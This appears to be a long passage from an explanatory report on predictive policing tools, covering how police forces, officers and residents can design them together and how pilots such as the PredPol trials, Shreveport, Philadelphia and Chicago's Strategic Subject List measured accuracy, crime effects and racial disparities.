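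In collaborative design, the participants first agree on a problem and on what police will do about it, then decide whether a prediction would help. If it would, they choose the data, decide which mistakes matter most, build a version that people can question, and test it on past cases. Throughout, someone records objections and what the force did about them. A team will often have to go back a step, but it should not skip the first steps, because a force that has already bought software has a reason to look for a problem that justifies using it.

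### The problem and the police response

Suppose a force wants to reduce burglaries in a row of houses beside a railway station, and residents say the back doors have poor locks. Helping them fit better ones would take weeks, so a forecast for tonight would be no use, but a list of last year's burglaries would show where to begin. If the force sends patrols instead, a nightly forecast might help, provided a car is available.

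The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* advises forces to start by defining the problem with evidence and researching the views and needs of the officers who will use the tool. It also suggests checking whether the force could act on the results, since software may score cases faster than staff can deal with them. Forces often underestimate this difficulty. According to Sayer and colleagues, Durham and Kent both stopped using predictive tools because of costs and a lack of resources.

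The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) suggests that forces first scan the market for AI products and then identify those that might fit their priorities. This helps a force keep up with technology, but it also makes it easy to describe a problem in terms that suit the product. In *Beyond Responsible AI*, the policing researcher Matt Bland warns that if police cannot judge suppliers' claims for themselves, the suppliers will "define both the problem and the proof of success".

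People inside one force may disagree about what a tool is for. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that his co-workers often found his department's crime maps disappointing because they looked like the ones they already drew with analysts. The modeller thought they had missed the point, which was that the software produced the maps automatically and saved several days of work. If everyone had agreed on that aim at the start, they would have counted a familiar-looking map as a success.

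Residents may question a tool's purpose. For *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) brought together community members, technical experts and police to discuss a crime-mapping application. According to Jorgensen and colleagues' summary, community members were more likely than the experts to question the motivation for the tool rather than how well it worked. Making the map more accurate cannot answer that objection, so a force needs to hear it before development begins.

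### Choosing the data and the costs of errors

Some data should be left out of a model even if they make it fit the records better. A modeller in a national justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that a senior foreign academic had asked why the ministry's reoffending model left out race, when race was so predictive. The modeller replied that the model could learn only from convictions. If courts convict people of one race more readily, adding race would make the model better at predicting convictions without making it better at predicting crime.

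Participants also need to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing a case. The table uses invented numbers for a tool that scores 1,000 women who have reported domestic violence, 100 of whom will suffer another serious attack.

| Rule | Women flagged | Later attacked, and flagged | Later attacked, but missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
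| Flag the 100 highest scores | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 88% |
| Flag the 300 highest scores | 300 | 75 | 25 | 225 | 75% |

The least accurate rule misses the fewest women, and women who have suffered violence might well prefer it. But if each flag leads to five hours of police work, this rule takes 1,500 hours, three times as many as flagging 100 women. A supervisor with 800 hours available would have to say that police could not give five hours to every flag. It is better to find this out at a meeting than when officers start closing cases after a token phone call.

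Sayer and colleagues describe the same choice from a force's side. They say a false alarm can invade privacy, intrude on people and waste resources, a miss can leave serious offences unprevented, and either error can damage the force's reputation. Reputation is a poor guide to this choice because newspapers are more likely to report a murder that police failed to foresee than a hundred people whom police watched needlessly. A force that worries mainly about its reputation will therefore tend to flag too many people.

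### A choice of three areas

The head of a predictive policing project in a large city expected officers to resent software that told them where to go, so the team designed a screen that showed the three areas with the highest predictions and let officers choose. The project head told Veale and colleagues that an officer might think the third area was the most likely, "and that's okay, that's good".

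This design addresses some of the distrust described earlier. An officer who knows that police arrested the local burglar yesterday can skip that area without disobeying an instruction. The design also makes mechanical compliance slightly harder, since the officer has to make a decision. But an officer could still always choose the nearest area, or one with a pleasant place to park, and the record would look the same.

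Letting officers choose among the three areas could reduce accuracy. Suppose the chance of a burglary during the shift is 6 per cent in the top area, 5 per cent in the next and 4 per cent in the last. Officers who always went to the top area would be in the right place on 6 shifts in 100, while officers who chose at random would be there on 5. Letting officers choose improves on the software only if their knowledge more than makes up that difference. If the three areas have almost the same score, the possible loss is small.

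When officers can choose between areas, those who follow only the advice they already agree with will keep choosing the area they expected. They won't visit the unfamiliar one, where they might have learned something new from the software. A force could look for this by recording which areas officers turn down. The project head hoped that offering a choice would increase officers' use of the predictions, but did not report measuring whether it had.

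### Eight variables instead of 18,000

A contractor for another large city's police, who built a knife-crime risk score for gang members, said the team cut the model from 18,000 variables to 200, then 20 and finally 8, "because it's important to see how it works". The team and the police had agreed beforehand that the model should be about 75 per cent accurate. Once it passed that mark, the team could give up further accuracy to make it simpler.

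An officer can check eight facts about a person against the file. If one of them is an arrest that ended without a charge, the officer has a specific reason to doubt the score, as the English officers did when they took a woman off their most-wanted list. With a short list, officers also can't excuse following a score mechanically by saying that nobody could have understood it, though they may still not read the list.

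The simplified model was still a random forest, like HART, so an officer could see which facts went in but not easily see how hundreds of trees had combined them. Leaving variables out can also create distrust. The head of analytics at a tax department told Veale and colleagues that people "lose faith" in a model that lacks their favourite warning signs, even before they look at its results. A police officer who has always watched for a particular sign might react the same way.

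Veale and colleagues do not report how accurate the larger versions were, so the effect of the simplification on accuracy is unknown. The 75 per cent target is also hard to interpret. If fewer than a quarter of the gang members went on to commit knife crime, a model that flagged none of them would have exceeded it. A better agreement would have set separate limits on missed cases and false alarms.

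The contractor also built the model with and without sensitive variables and showed the police how much each version gained. This let the police choose openly, but it left out the people the model scored, who might also have objected to some of the eight remaining variables.

The same tax department was less open than the knife-crime team. It did not show its auditors which risk indicators had raised a taxpayer's score, because it feared that they would follow the indicators and ignore the model's result. The worry is reasonable, since some custody officers who learned that a model counts previous arrests might start treating any long arrest record as a high score. But officers who cannot see the indicators cannot notice when one is wrong, and that seems the more serious risk in policing.

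### Trying the tool on past cases

Before a tool affects anybody, a force can test it on old cases with known outcomes. Officers would read each file as it stood at the time, make their own decision, look at the tool's output and then say whether they would change their minds. The cases should come from another district, so that the officers don't remember how they ended.

The selection should include cases that the tool got badly wrong. Sayer and colleagues recommend showing users such failures during training, and cite research suggesting that warning users to check the computer's advice does not reduce automation bias enough. An officer who has seen a tool give a low risk grade to a woman whose partner later attacked her will probably check the next low grade more carefully.

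Residents can take part in a version of this exercise for maps. They can look at the squares that the software would have marked last month, and might point out that one covers a hostel whose staff report every incident, while people on the next street have stopped calling the police. Local staff can find technical faults too. The Dutch intelligence officers noticed that CAS seemed to place daytime burglaries at the start of the period when the occupants were out. If they had found this in a trial on old cases, the data scientists would have had fewer reasons to defend the calculation.

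Old cases cannot show what officers will do on a busy shift, or whether a patrol would have prevented a burglary.

### Recording objections

People stop objecting when nothing happens. Scottish staff repeatedly reported the same misleading form, then stopped. A useful record would include each objection, who raised it, what the force decided and why. After the Dutch complaint that CAS predicted car break-ins where cars were not allowed, the force could have recorded that a data scientist had checked the location and found a parking area. The intelligence officer might have disagreed, but anyone could then have visited the location to check.

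The College of Policing's *The governance and risk assessment process of artificial intelligence (AI)* advises forces to record trade-offs, such as accuracy given up to make a model easier to explain, and to publish documents where appropriate. But that record covers only what the developers chose to weigh, so a resident's objection to the force having the tool at all needs a separate entry.

### RUDI

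RUDI is the most detailed British guide to these steps, and the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser funded its development. Its name stands for four stages:

- Rationale: a team with different kinds of expertise writes a business case, which defines terms such as "high harm", sets out what the tool is for and estimates its costs.
- Unification: the team joins data from separate police systems and checks their quality.
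- Development: data scientists build and compare models, test them for bias and record their choices.
- Implementation: the force tests how the model fits into daily work and plans how to maintain it.

The records kept during development include data cards and model cards. A data card describes a dataset's contents and flaws. A model card describes the model's weaknesses and how the developers built it, including small decisions such as treating a suspect's age of five as a typing error. If the force published the cards, outsiders could use them to check the work.

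The business case should also list uses for which the tool is unsuitable. Sayer and colleagues cite Chicago's Strategic Subject List as a warning. The list was meant to identify people for help that might keep them away from gun violence, but an evaluation found that being on it was linked to a higher chance of arrest for a shooting. Officers who receive a list of names without instructions are likely to follow their usual practice.

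Sayer and colleagues developed RUDI from a review of research and from six interviews in 2023 at a large English force that had built a pilot model for ranking suspects. They then tried the early part of RUDI with a smaller force that wanted to rank suspects who cause serious harm. Between April and July 2024 they met that force's team eight times to work on a business case and interviewed 12 officers and other police stakeholders, alone or in small groups.

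This trial showed that a force could use the guide to plan a project when the people who wrote it were present. It did not cover the three later stages, so no officer made a decision with a model that had gone through the whole process. All the participants Sayer and colleagues describe came from the police side. A team of officers and data scientists would probably notice that a score is hard to use in a custody suite, but might miss how it would look to the suspect's family.

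### The Playbook and the Checklist

In 2025 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, published an AI Playbook that gathers existing guidance and sets out the stages of a project. *Demystifying the adoption of AI in police forces across England & Wales* (2025), a report by the technology industry body techUK, says the Playbook calls on forces to engage the public so that people understand the technology and continue to trust the police. This kind of engagement means explaining a tool to residents, which a force can do after it has made every decision about the tool.

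The Playbook also advises forces to work out which groups a tool might affect differently and to check for racial disparities. Jorgensen and colleagues object that it gives little guidance on how to do such evaluations, and that forces rarely carry them out or publish them.

The Council produced the other document, the Responsible AI Checklist, with a research project called PROBabLE Futures. According to techUK, the checklist includes a reminder that not every policing problem needs AI, and questions about a proposed tool for the force to discuss with its ethics committee. The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) recommends the checklist to forces and says it includes case studies with examples of red, orange and green flags. Bland reports that completing it is increasingly a condition of funding, but notes that its purpose is to help a force decide whether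 to use a tool. The checklist does not measure the tool's effects once it is in use, so a force could answer every question well and still not know whether its officers make better decisions with the tool.

The contract may matter as much as either document. The College warns that the more ready-made a product is, the less a force can adapt it, train it on local data or change it to reduce bias. Building a tool jointly with a supplier gives the designers more opportunity to work with officers, though it can take more time and money. If residents object to the use of arrest data after the force has signed a contract, the supplier may not let the force remove that data.

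### What a mixed workshop accepted and rejected

Jorgensen and colleagues tried out a method for use before a police force has chosen a product. They held a one-day workshop in the UK with 30 participants (15 police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics). The participants discussed 13 uses of AI in six mixed groups, changing groups at midday, with racial bias as the explicit theme. For each use, they read a short information sheet and filled in a worksheet. They could rate the use green (low risk, minimal checks), amber (specific settings only, with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy).

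The groups completed 76 worksheets, some without a rating. The table shows the results for the three uses closest to the tools discussed so far.

| Use | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot mapping | 3 groups | 0 groups |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 groups | 4 groups |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 3 groups | 2 groups |

All four groups that rated the prediction of reoffending rejected the idea itself. They thought that bias was "still baked into this" and doubted that a score would prevent any crime. Some suggested asking what would help a person avoid reoffending, such as housing or a job. That would require a different tool, different data and someone who could provide housing.

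The groups accepted hotspot mapping because they thought it reasonable for police to plan where to send officers, but they set conditions. They objected to maps based mainly on arrests and did not think more arrests were a worthy goal in themselves. They wanted the maps to use wider sources of data, and they wanted other agencies to use the maps too. A force that maps arrests and then sends officers to make more would not meet these conditions, even though it could truthfully say that the workshop had accepted hotspot mapping.

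One suggestion for tools that predict who might become a victim was to ask victims and survivors whether the questions made sense. This would have suited VioGén, because its results depend on what a frightened woman is willing to tell an officer.

These ratings come from a handful of groups whose members talked to each other, so they are a weak guide to what other people think. The organisers recruited mainly through the network of a national plan to reduce racial disparities in policing, so most participants were already willing to work with the police. All the groups discussed the uses in the same order, so tiredness or earlier discussion may have affected later ratings. One participant pointed out that young people were missing.

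### When officers and residents want different things

A force that designs a system collaboratively still has to decide whose wishes to follow. One national head of predictive policing told Veale and colleagues that it was hard to discuss fairness with officers, who tended to focus on "where they think they can catch someone". The motorcycle police were delighted with their directions because the directions led them to one offender after another. A tool designed only with such officers would probably become better at producing arrests, the goal that the workshop groups questioned.

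Residents are not always more sceptical than the police. Jorgensen and colleagues found their mixed groups more accepting of AI than the Police Scotland staff in a similar study, who also wanted forces to consult them. Residents disagree among themselves too. A shopkeeper may welcome a patrol that moves on a woman asking for money outside, but that woman is also a member of the public whom the map affects.

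Evidence does not necessarily settle such disagreements. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ziosi and Pruss of reactions to a crime-prediction algorithm in Chicago. Community groups used evidence of the algorithm's bias to argue for liberation and healing, while public officials used the same evidence in ways that reinforced existing power structures. More data would not have resolved the disagreement, because it was about what the police should be doing.

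Police and community representatives can be in the same room and still not take part equally. Some community representatives at the workshop seemed conscious of their lack of technical knowledge and needed encouragement to speak. Many of the police knew similarly little about AI but did not seem to need as much encouragement. A chair who waits for people to volunteer will therefore hear more from the police.

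### Consultation after the decision

A force can also use participation to make a settled decision look like a shared one. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that police forces, suppliers and policymakers would be misusing their work if they presented it as backing for a tool or as proof of consultation. People who think that working with the police is the wrong strategy did not attend, so the ratings do not reflect their refusal.

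In Britain, the College of Policing's *Governance* calls independent scrutiny vital but advisory, and leaves the decision to deploy with the chief constable. This makes it clear to the public who is responsible. It also means that a force can adopt a tool over an ethics committee's objections and still cite the committee's involvement in a press release.

A simple way to test whether a consultation was real is to compare its date with the date of the contract. If the force signed the contract before it consulted anyone, participants could at most change details. A force could make its consultation more credible by publishing the objections it rejected and its reasons. According to Bland, the new national police AI centre is building a public register of tools, which would be a convenient place to publish this information.

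### Usable tools that do harm

Making a tool easier to use increases its effect, whether good or bad. Plainfield's police wasted money on inaccurate predictions, but officers hardly looked at them, so the errors are unlikely to have harmed many residents. With a clear, well-explained map of the same predictions, officers might have patrolled the wrong streets every night.

In the English force whose officers checked the files behind its scores, the tool was easy to question, and several officers had given its developers feedback. Even so, some officers used the scores to offer help and others used them to choose whom to arrest first. Good design made the tool useful for both purposes, but neither the design nor the feedback determined which one an officer chose.

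### Whether collaborative design improves decisions

None of these studies shows that collaborative design improves officers' decisions. Veale and colleagues interviewed designers and managers but did not measure what officers did with the three areas or the eight variables. Sayer and colleagues got only as far as a business case. Jorgensen and colleagues collected opinions about tools that participants had read about on an information sheet, and Haque and colleagues reported on the questions people raised. In West Yorkshire, developers changed the burglary maps after officers commented on them, but this does not show that officers then made better decisions.

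The College of Policing's *Predictive analytics and the social organisation of police work* describes a University of Surrey doctoral project that includes a case study of one English police ethics committee and its impact on the development and use of predictive policing. Because the study relies on documents, it may show whether the committee's scrutiny changed the tools, but it is less likely to show whether those changes helped officers make decisions.

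The argument for collaborative design therefore rests mostly on particular faults that officers or residents could have pointed out earlier, such as the missing reasons in CAS. Consulting them is worthwhile because a few meetings take little time compared with ten years of running a system whose value nobody can establish. The argument gives less reason to trust the resulting system. People tend to like a tool they helped design, so they may follow it more readily, much as explanations can raise trust without improving judgement.

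A direct test would give the same cases to two groups of officers. One group would use a version of the tool that officers and residents had helped design, and the other would use the developer's original. Neither group should include anyone who had worked on the design. The researchers would count how often each group followed correct output and overrode mistakes, and use a separate form to ask officers which version they preferred.

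## Testing a system in a pilot before adopting it

A police force deciding whether to buy a risk map or score needs to know whether the software predicts what it should, whether officers use it as intended, and whether that use reduces crime or harm. A system can succeed on one of these and fail on another. Plainfield's officers hardly looked at their map, so even perfect predictions could have done little to prevent burglaries there. Crime can also fall in poorly chosen squares, because a police car may deter burglars wherever it stops.

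A pilot is a limited trial that helps a police force decide whether to adopt, change or drop a system, using measurements chosen before the trial starts. A force that turns the software on in two stations and only asks how it went six months later has not run a pilot, because it did not decide beforehand what to measure.

### A pilot in four stages

The table sets out a pilot for a burglary map.

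| Stage | Who sees the map | What the force measures | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody on patrol | The share of burglaries that fall in the marked squares | A simple map of last year's burglaries does as well |
| Limited use | One or two teams | Dosage, overrides and the reasons for them | Officers don't open the map or have no time to act on it |
| Randomised comparison | Districts or days chosen by lot | Burglaries, stops, arrests and waiting times for other calls | Harm passes a limit set in advance |
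| Published decision | Everyone | The results, judged by rules written before the trial | The results miss the target |

Running the system without showing officers its predictions is inexpensive, and no resident is stopped because of it. It also gives the best measure of accuracy, because police responses to the predictions can't affect the results. A trial with limited use by officers is too small to show an effect on crime, but it can reveal practical problems, such as a map that takes five minutes to load.

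For the randomised comparison, the force has to decide what to compare the system with. If the other districts carry on as usual, the trial tests the map and the extra patrols together. To test the map alone, the force has to give the other districts the same extra patrols and send them to squares chosen by an analyst or from an ordinary crime map.

The rules for deciding whether to adopt the map should include numbers. A force might commit to adopting it only if burglary falls by at least 10 per cent relative to the comparison districts and chance is an unlikely explanation. Without such a rule, people who have spent a year on the project will decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

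### How many crimes a trial needs

Crime counts go up and down by chance. Suppose that, during a trial, the expected number of burglaries is 20 in the districts without the system and 16 in the districts with it, because the system cuts burglary by 20 per cent. The true difference is 4. If burglaries happen independently, the typical chance variation in that difference is the square root of 20 + 16, which is 6.

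| Expected burglaries without the system | With the system | True difference | Typical chance variation | Chance that the trial detects the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 6 | about 10% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 30 | about 90% |

The last column uses the usual standard, under which a system with no effect would wrongly appear effective or harmful in 5 per cent of trials. Nearly a quarter of the small trials would show more burglaries with the system than without it, even though it works.

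Real trials have to cover even more crimes, because one burglary makes another nearby more likely and crime varies with the seasons. In the comparison districts of the Shreveport trial described below, property crimes averaged 46 a month before the trial, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If the crimes had been independent and occurred at a steady rate, the standard deviation would have been about 6.8.

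### Los Angeles and Kent

The best-known trials tested PredPol's formula. The paper reporting them had seven authors. Two of them, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, and five of the seven held its stock. The two without stock worked for the police forces in the trials.

Mohler and colleagues ran silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles, scoring only predictions that patrols had not seen. In Kent, over 58 days in early 2013, an analyst spent three to four hours a day choosing 80 squares, mostly using information about prolific offenders. The software also chose 80, and patrols saw neither set. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, patrols used one set each day, so the researchers scored the other.

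| Division | Crimes in the software's squares | Crimes in the analyst's squares |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |

The software did better in all three divisions. The researchers used one-sided significance tests, which check only whether it was better, not whether it was worse. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.06 and 0.08 for the Kent results, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the Los Angeles result would still be well below it. The silent tests also involved only two analysts, one in each country.

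A simple crime map may have been harder for the software to beat than either analyst. The researchers checked maps that ranked squares by their crimes over the past three or seven days, and the seven-day map did about as well as the analysts. But the software's squares changed slowly. In Southwest, 97 per cent stayed the same from one day to the next, and 62 per cent were still there 30 days later. A map of the whole past year's crime, which the trial did not include, would also have changed slowly and might have come much closer to the software.

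The field trial took place only in Los Angeles, in three divisions, on 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a random draw determined whether officers received map squares chosen by the software or by the analyst. The printed maps looked the same, and neither officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds of map. The design is strong because the same officers faced the same local problems under both conditions.

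Mohler and colleagues' main result, a 7.4 per cent fall in crime, comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the squares with days when they spent less, not from comparing the two kinds of day. With the software's squares, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of about 58. The 95 per cent interval for the fall, a range that allows for chance error, is roughly 1 to 14 per cent.

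The random draw decided whose squares officers got, but not how long they stayed. Officers patrolled the squares when they had time to spare, and they would have less of it on days with many crimes. Longer patrols would therefore coincide with lower crime even if the patrols had no effect.

The estimated effect for the analysts' squares was about half as large as for the software's squares, and could easily reflect no real effect. But the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, the typical size of a chance error. It could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the software's squares worked better.

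The published counts also allow a rough version of the comparison that the random draw was designed for.

| Division | Crimes per day with the software's squares | Crimes per day with the analyst's squares |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

These counts may leave out a few shifts, but the differences are tiny. The trial gives good evidence that the software found more crime than the analysts did, but almost no evidence that using the software instead of the analysts reduced crime. Every day of the trial included directed patrols, so it could not measure the effect of the patrols themselves by random comparison.

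Mohler and colleagues nevertheless projected that the software would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year. They multiplied the 4.3 crimes by an estimated cost per crime, using no patrol at all as the baseline. They projected that patrols guided by analysts would save $8.2 million, so even by their own estimates, only about half of the saving would come from using the software instead of analysts.

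### Shreveport's uneven patrols

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a forecasting model they had built. It estimated each block-sized square's chance of at least one property crime in the next month. The map showed squares above 40 per cent in orange and those above 60 per cent in red. RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the experiment.

Six districts took part for seven months. The police grouped districts with similar crime levels and drew lots within each group to choose the three that would get the forecast map. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crime. All six could pay officers overtime for special patrols, because the trial was meant to isolate the effect of the forecast.

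Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in districts that used the forecast and by about 24 in those that did not. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54. The forecast could therefore have cut crime by a third or raised it by a quarter, and the trial might not have detected the change. RAND calculated that the trial had a good chance of detecting a fall in crime only if it was about 30 per cent or more.

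The pilot had other problems besides its size. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers should do in the marked squares, but the meetings never took place. Two of the forecast districts shared a command, and officers there drove in pairs and were freed from routine calls. They stopped people who were breaking minor ordinances or acting suspiciously and asked them about local burglaries. The third district had a different commander, who concentrated on drugs and truancy. Officers there drove alone and still had to answer calls.

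Effort in the three forecast districts also dropped sharply halfway through, from about 1,200 hours a month between June and August to about 400 a month after that, as officers fell ill, went on leave or chose other overtime. Meanwhile, the analysts began adding recent crimes and emergency calls to the forecast maps at officers' request, which made the maps more useful but also more like the ones in the comparison districts.

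The Shreveport pilot produced no detectable benefit over ordinary crime maps. But officers used a mixture of tactics, and the hours they spent on them fell by two-thirds, so the result provides little evidence about whether forecasts can reduce crime. Even if officers had carried out the tactics as planned, the forecasts might not have helped much, because the marked squares hardly changed from month to month. RAND's researchers watched officers look at new maps and say they already knew where the hot spots were.

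In the first four months, however, property crime in the two districts that shared a command fell by 35 per cent relative to their comparison districts. RAND found this by dividing up the results afterwards and running 18 statistical tests, one of which could be expected to look significant by chance. The gap between the two groups of districts had also been as wide several times in the five years before the trial. RAND rightly treats the 35 per cent fall as a reason to test that command's tactics again, but a supplier might quote the figure without these caveats.

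NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, funded the experiment and reports lessons for later trials. Both groups should use the same tactics with the same effort, and someone should check that they do. Researchers should also find out whether officers using the two kinds of map would go to different places. A force could compare the maps in an afternoon, before paying for any overtime.

### Three patrol responses in Philadelphia

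Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 Philadelphia police districts to four groups of five. In three groups, officers were told at roll call about the map cells where the software predicted crime. One of these groups also sent a marked car to those cells, and another sent an unmarked car. The fourth group continued to work without the software. The property crime phase ran from 8 am to 4 pm each day for 90 days in the summer of 2015.

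| Police response | Property crime compared with the group without software | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Roll call only | 11% more | 57% fewer to 175% more |
| Marked car | 31% fewer | 73% fewer to 78% more |
| Unmarked car | 13% more | 57% fewer to 184% more |

The paper's summary says that marked cars brought "substantial benefits". The estimated effect is large, but the interval includes both a large fall in crime and a large rise. Crime was also about 40 per cent less likely in the marked-car areas in the eight hours after the shift, but this result was not statistically significant either. A marked police car plausibly deters thieves better than an unmarked one, and this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

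The crime counts were low because the cells were small. The researchers counted crimes in the three cells per district and the cells around them, since officers could not drive around one block without crossing its neighbours. Even with those surrounding cells, the five districts without software had only 68 property crimes in these areas in the whole phase. At that rate, reaching the 500 in the example above would take nearly two years.

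The timing of the crimes adds further uncertainty. The researchers had to use the time when someone reported a crime, because the police data did not allow a better estimate. If a car was stolen overnight and its owner called the police at nine in the morning, the theft counted against the day shift, which could not have prevented it.

A second phase that winter covered violent crime in the evening. Recorded violence was higher in all three groups with the software than in the group without it, by 56 per cent in the roll-call group. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the districts without software had only 24 violent crimes in the areas counted. The 31 per cent fall deserves similar caution to the 56 per cent difference, which few people would take as evidence that telling officers about a map causes violence.

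Ratcliffe and colleagues analysed every district in its assigned group, even when a car broke down or its crew was busy with an arrest. Leaving out those days would have made the patrols look more reliable than a force could expect them to be. The cars had no location devices, so the amount of patrolling is an estimate from the observers' notes.

Because the comparison districts got neither the software nor a dedicated car, the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A marked car sent to cells chosen from an ordinary crime map might have worked just as well.

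### A change of settings as an experiment

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a draft paper with the same title as Marciniak's study, uses an unplanned comparison from an American city of more than a million people. On 20 November 2019, the police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime map. Officers got a new set of boxes, but the software kept calculating the old set in the background.

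Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received with boxes that the old settings would have marked but officers never saw. The boxes officers received had about 2.9 fewer serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30 per cent less crime. Crime also fell in the neighbouring squares, so it had apparently not moved there.

This is the most encouraging evidence that marked boxes can prevent crime, but the 95 per cent interval runs from almost no effect to twice the estimate. Jabri also had no record of where officers went. The main sign that they visited the boxes is that reports of gunfire rose there, perhaps because officers heard the shots themselves. Since the other boxes got no special attention, the study measures the effect of sending police to a risky place, not whether PredPol chose the place better than an analyst would have.

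Jabri also compared arrests by race. In the boxes that officers received, arrests of white people for serious violence fell, while arrests of Black people for it hardly changed. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance when only the boxes are counted (p = 0.085), but chance is a less likely explanation when neighbouring squares are included (p = 0.019). It is unclear from these figures whether fewer white people offended or police treated the groups differently. Traffic arrests of Black people rose, but the increase was barely statistically significant. Jabri found no clear racial difference for burglary or car theft.

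A trial that counted only crimes would have looked like a success and missed all of this. Before the trial, a force should therefore plan to record stops and arrests by race and decide how large a racial gap would lead it to end the trial.

### Chicago's list of names

Chicago piloted its Strategic Subject List in 2013. The list named 426 people, and the police gave the names to district commanders for preventive work. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot. The same three researchers had written RAND's Shreveport report.

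The commanders got little practical guidance on what that work should be. Officers could visit a listed person at home to offer help, watch them more closely, or do nothing. People were not put on the list at random, so the evaluation compared them with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects in unsolved cases, which could explain the extra arrests.

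Some of those arrests may have been justified. But if the police had judged the list by how many people on it they later arrested, it would have looked accurate partly because officers were using it. An outcome that police do not control, such as whether someone is shot, is a better test.

### When protection hides a correct prediction

When police act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm in their records. Suppose a tool grades 100 women as high risk, and 40 of them would be attacked again without protection. Police protect all 100 and prevent half of the attacks. The records then show 20 attacks, so the tool's precision appears to be 20 per cent instead of 40. If protection were perfect, its precision would appear to be zero. A tool retrained on those records would rate similar women as safe.

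The same thing can happen with maps. NIJ warns in its summary that offenders' reactions to policing can change how accurate a forecast looks. In Southwest Los Angeles, 46 crimes fell in the software's squares on days when patrols did not have them and 38 on days when they did. A difference of eight could easily be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if patrols deterred some of the crime. To avoid this effect, Ratcliffe and colleagues reported the software's accuracy only for districts that were not using it.

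Police can test a new risk tool without withholding protection from women in danger if they calculate its grades without acting on them and keep using the existing grades to assign protection. Suppose the existing system grades 600 women as medium risk, and they all get the same protection. The new tool would have graded 100 of them high. If 30 of those 100 are attacked again, compared with 50 of the other 500, the new grades reflect a real difference in danger, because both groups had the same protection. Officers may have done more for the women who worried them most, in which case the true difference is even larger.

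### Pilots of tools for assessing people

The College of Policing piloted its DARA questionnaire against DASH, the older domestic abuse checklist. DARA puts more weight on controlling behaviour, which an officer looking for injuries can miss. In the pilot, victims told officers more about this behaviour when officers used the new questions. That is a useful result, but it would take a larger and longer study to show whether fewer victims were attacked afterwards.

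Babuta's doctoral thesis, *Behavioural Analytics in Policing*, followed a pilot in one of the UK's largest forces. From October 2021 to May 2022, officers in two units that supervise offenders tried out a screen showing a harm score and a forecast. The harm score ranged from "low" to "super high" and was based on the offences a person had already been charged with. The forecast estimated how likely someone with a lower score was to move into the top groups.

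Six constables, three sergeants and two inspectors answered Babuta's survey. None of the nine constables and sergeants found either the score or the forecast useful, and none used the score regularly. The two inspectors found both useful. Eleven people are too few to represent a force, but the interviews help explain why the inspectors' answers differed from the others'.

One constable said a single person's details took three to five minutes to load. Another found 900 people with high scores in one area and had no intention of going through them all. A sergeant found that young people the unit already considered dangerous were missing from the top groups. The system left out uncharged suspects and offences in other force areas. One sergeant was "as confused as when I started" after the training, which was an hour on Skype.

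The inspectors had been more involved in planning the system, and they used it to get an overview of a whole area. One said it had identified people under 25 whom nobody was actively supervising. Babuta points out that the inspectors also reported to the person in charge of the project, which gave them a reason to stress its benefits. A force that had asked only its inspectors would have concluded that the pilot was going well.

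Babuta separately interviewed experts, who worried about biased data, forecasts that couldn't be explained and officers who might feel unable to overrule a computer. The officers in the pilot mostly complained that the screen was slow, lacked photographs and didn't connect to their other systems. The experts' worries may have been premature, since a score that takes five minutes to appear is unlikely to sway officers.

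The force could not tell from the pilot whether the system worked, because it had not decided beforehand what would count as success. Most of the officers also did not distinguish the score from the forecast, so Babuta could not evaluate the forecast. Babuta concludes that there was not enough evidence to put the system into long-term use, and recommends a fixed test period with stated goals and an independent review, after which the project should continue only if it meets the goals.

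### Harm during a trial

A trial affects people before anyone knows whether the system works. In Shreveport, officers in the forecast districts filled in 786 cards on people they had stopped as suspicious. The police had not collected such cards systematically before, so nobody can say whether the experiment led to more stops. Officers told RAND that residents had become friendlier and now waved at patrol cars, though the people who had been stopped might have given a different account.

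People outside the marked areas can lose out too. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that taking cars from ordinary duty in Philadelphia may have made other callers wait longer, and that borrowing unmarked cars may have hampered drug investigations. They did not measure either effect. A force could do so from the call records it already keeps.

A silent pilot, in which nobody acts on the new tool's output, raises a problem when the tool grades people. If the new software gives a woman the highest risk grade while the existing system rates her risk as low, the force has a warning that nobody is acting on. One solution is to have a specialist outside the trial check the most alarming cases and step in where necessary. The force would then have to report those cases separately, because the intervention may have prevented an attack. Acting on the warnings is worth this small loss of accuracy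 in the results.

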